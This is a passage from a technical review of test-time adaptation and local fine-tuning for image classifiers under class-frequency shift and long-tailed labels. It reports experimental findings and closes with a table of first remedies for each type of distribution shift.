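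Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, found that matching these statistics helps considerably with only a narrow set of shifts and sometimes reduces accuracy. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) cites further studies in which matching helped less or did harm when class frequencies and images changed together.

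Newer experiments seem to contradict these warnings. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tested seven adaptation methods on 5,000 clean pictures with changed class frequencies, and none changed accuracy by more than half a point. One likely reason is that the network was a vision transformer, which normalises each picture separately, so other pictures in the batch cannot shift its features. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that networks with this kind of normalisation were more stable during adaptation and failed less often.

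The class imbalance in the test was also mild. The most common of the 1,000 classes was 100 times as frequent as the rarest but made up less than half a percent of the pictures, far less than zebras would in pictures taken near a herd.

Vision transformers can still fail under a stronger imbalance, because many adaptation methods train the network on its own predictions. If the network labels too many pictures "deer", it learns to predict deer more often, so the error grows. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested this on corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes. At any time, 50 classes supplied about 84% of the pictures, and the dominant classes changed with each new type of corruption.

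One remedy is to keep a list of recent predictions, rescale them until the class frequencies match a chosen target, and then train on the rescaled predictions. The table shows the average error in percent over three runs.

| Adaptation speed | No rescaling | Rescaled to equal frequencies | Rescaled to the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
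| Low | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

During fast adaptation, the network without rescaling collapsed in two of the three runs, predicting fewer and fewer classes. Rescaling prevented this even with the wrong target. Slow adaptation was already stable, and rescaling slightly raised the error. A team that adapts a classifier without labels should therefore start slowly and watch how many classes it predicts, although that number can also drop because a herd has arrived.

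A changed class mix can improve accuracy if the method uses it as evidence. When the last 50 pictures all show zebras, the next blurred animal is probably a zebra. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that most adaptation methods for the foundation model CLIP ignore this information. They stayed close to zero-shot accuracy and did worse as classes became more clustered in time. Two methods that estimate class frequencies from each batch improved with more clustering, reaching 53.5% and 71.0% accuracy when the classes arrived one after another.

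CLIP's web training data is also long-tailed. In *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that CLIP is less confident and less accurate on things that were rare in that data. Methods that create altered copies of each picture and trust the most confident predictions inherit this bias. Wu and colleagues reduce it by estimating a separate correction for each class from the incoming pictures.

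### Local training when rare classes are the problem

Hulkund and colleagues compared small local training sets with much larger general pools, and their results suggest how much local training depends on class frequencies. GeoDE has roughly equal numbers of pictures in each of its 40 classes. Networks trained on 500 local pictures matched or beat one trained on about 53,000 general pictures at two of the four deployments and came within 2 points at a third. At the fourth, the network trained on local pictures reached 45% and the one trained on the general pool reached 89%.

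The street trees have long-tailed labels, and the local sets did worse on them in all four cities. Los Angeles has 175 genera in this benchmark, so its 1,500 local pictures average fewer than nine per genus, and many genera must have had only one or two. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the result, because local training also did badly in Calgary, which has only 30 genera. Trees are also harder to tell apart than stoves and bicycles, and pre-training on everyday photographs helps less with them.

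These scores are plain accuracy, so they don't show accuracy on the rare genera separately. The camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues is more relevant to rare species because it reports class-averaged recall, which fell by more than 20 points after naive fine-tuning on a site's own labels. Local training helps with a rare class only if the local collection has more pictures of it than the general one. This is possible for a plant that grows mainly in wilderness but unlikely for an animal that rarely passes the camera.

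### A first remedy for each failure

When several failures occur together, a team should deal with a change in appearance before it estimates class frequencies from the classifier's predictions, because those estimates rely on error rates that the change has altered. After each remedy, the team should measure recall again on labelled local pictures that it has not used for training. The table lists a reasonable first step for each failure.

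| Failure | Sign | Check | First remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Familiar species do worse in surroundings that were rare or absent in training | Feature drift test, then recall by background on labelled local pictures | Crop the animals and add training pictures from more places | Crops keep the site's light, angle and blur, and the detector can miss animals |
| Appearance shift within a class | Recall falls even on cropped animals and within each known group | Recall of that class on labelled pictures from both sites | Fine-tune on local labels while limiting how far the network can change | Recall falls on species with few local pictures |
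| Subpopulation shift | Recall within each group is steady, but a weak group has become more common | Group proportions from timestamps or other records, and recall by group from labels | Retrain the last layer on group-balanced pictures | More false alarms, and the loss of a clue that still holds at the site |
| Long-tailed labels | Rare classes do badly even at familiar sites | Recall of each class against its number of training pictures | Adjust the logits for bias and add varied pictures of rare classes | Lower recall on common classes and more false alarms for rare ones |
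| Label shift | Recall of each class is steady, but the class mix has changed | Class shares in a random labelled sample from the site | Correct the predictions with the local class frequencies | Wrong frequencies make errors worse, and a share of zero hides a species completely |
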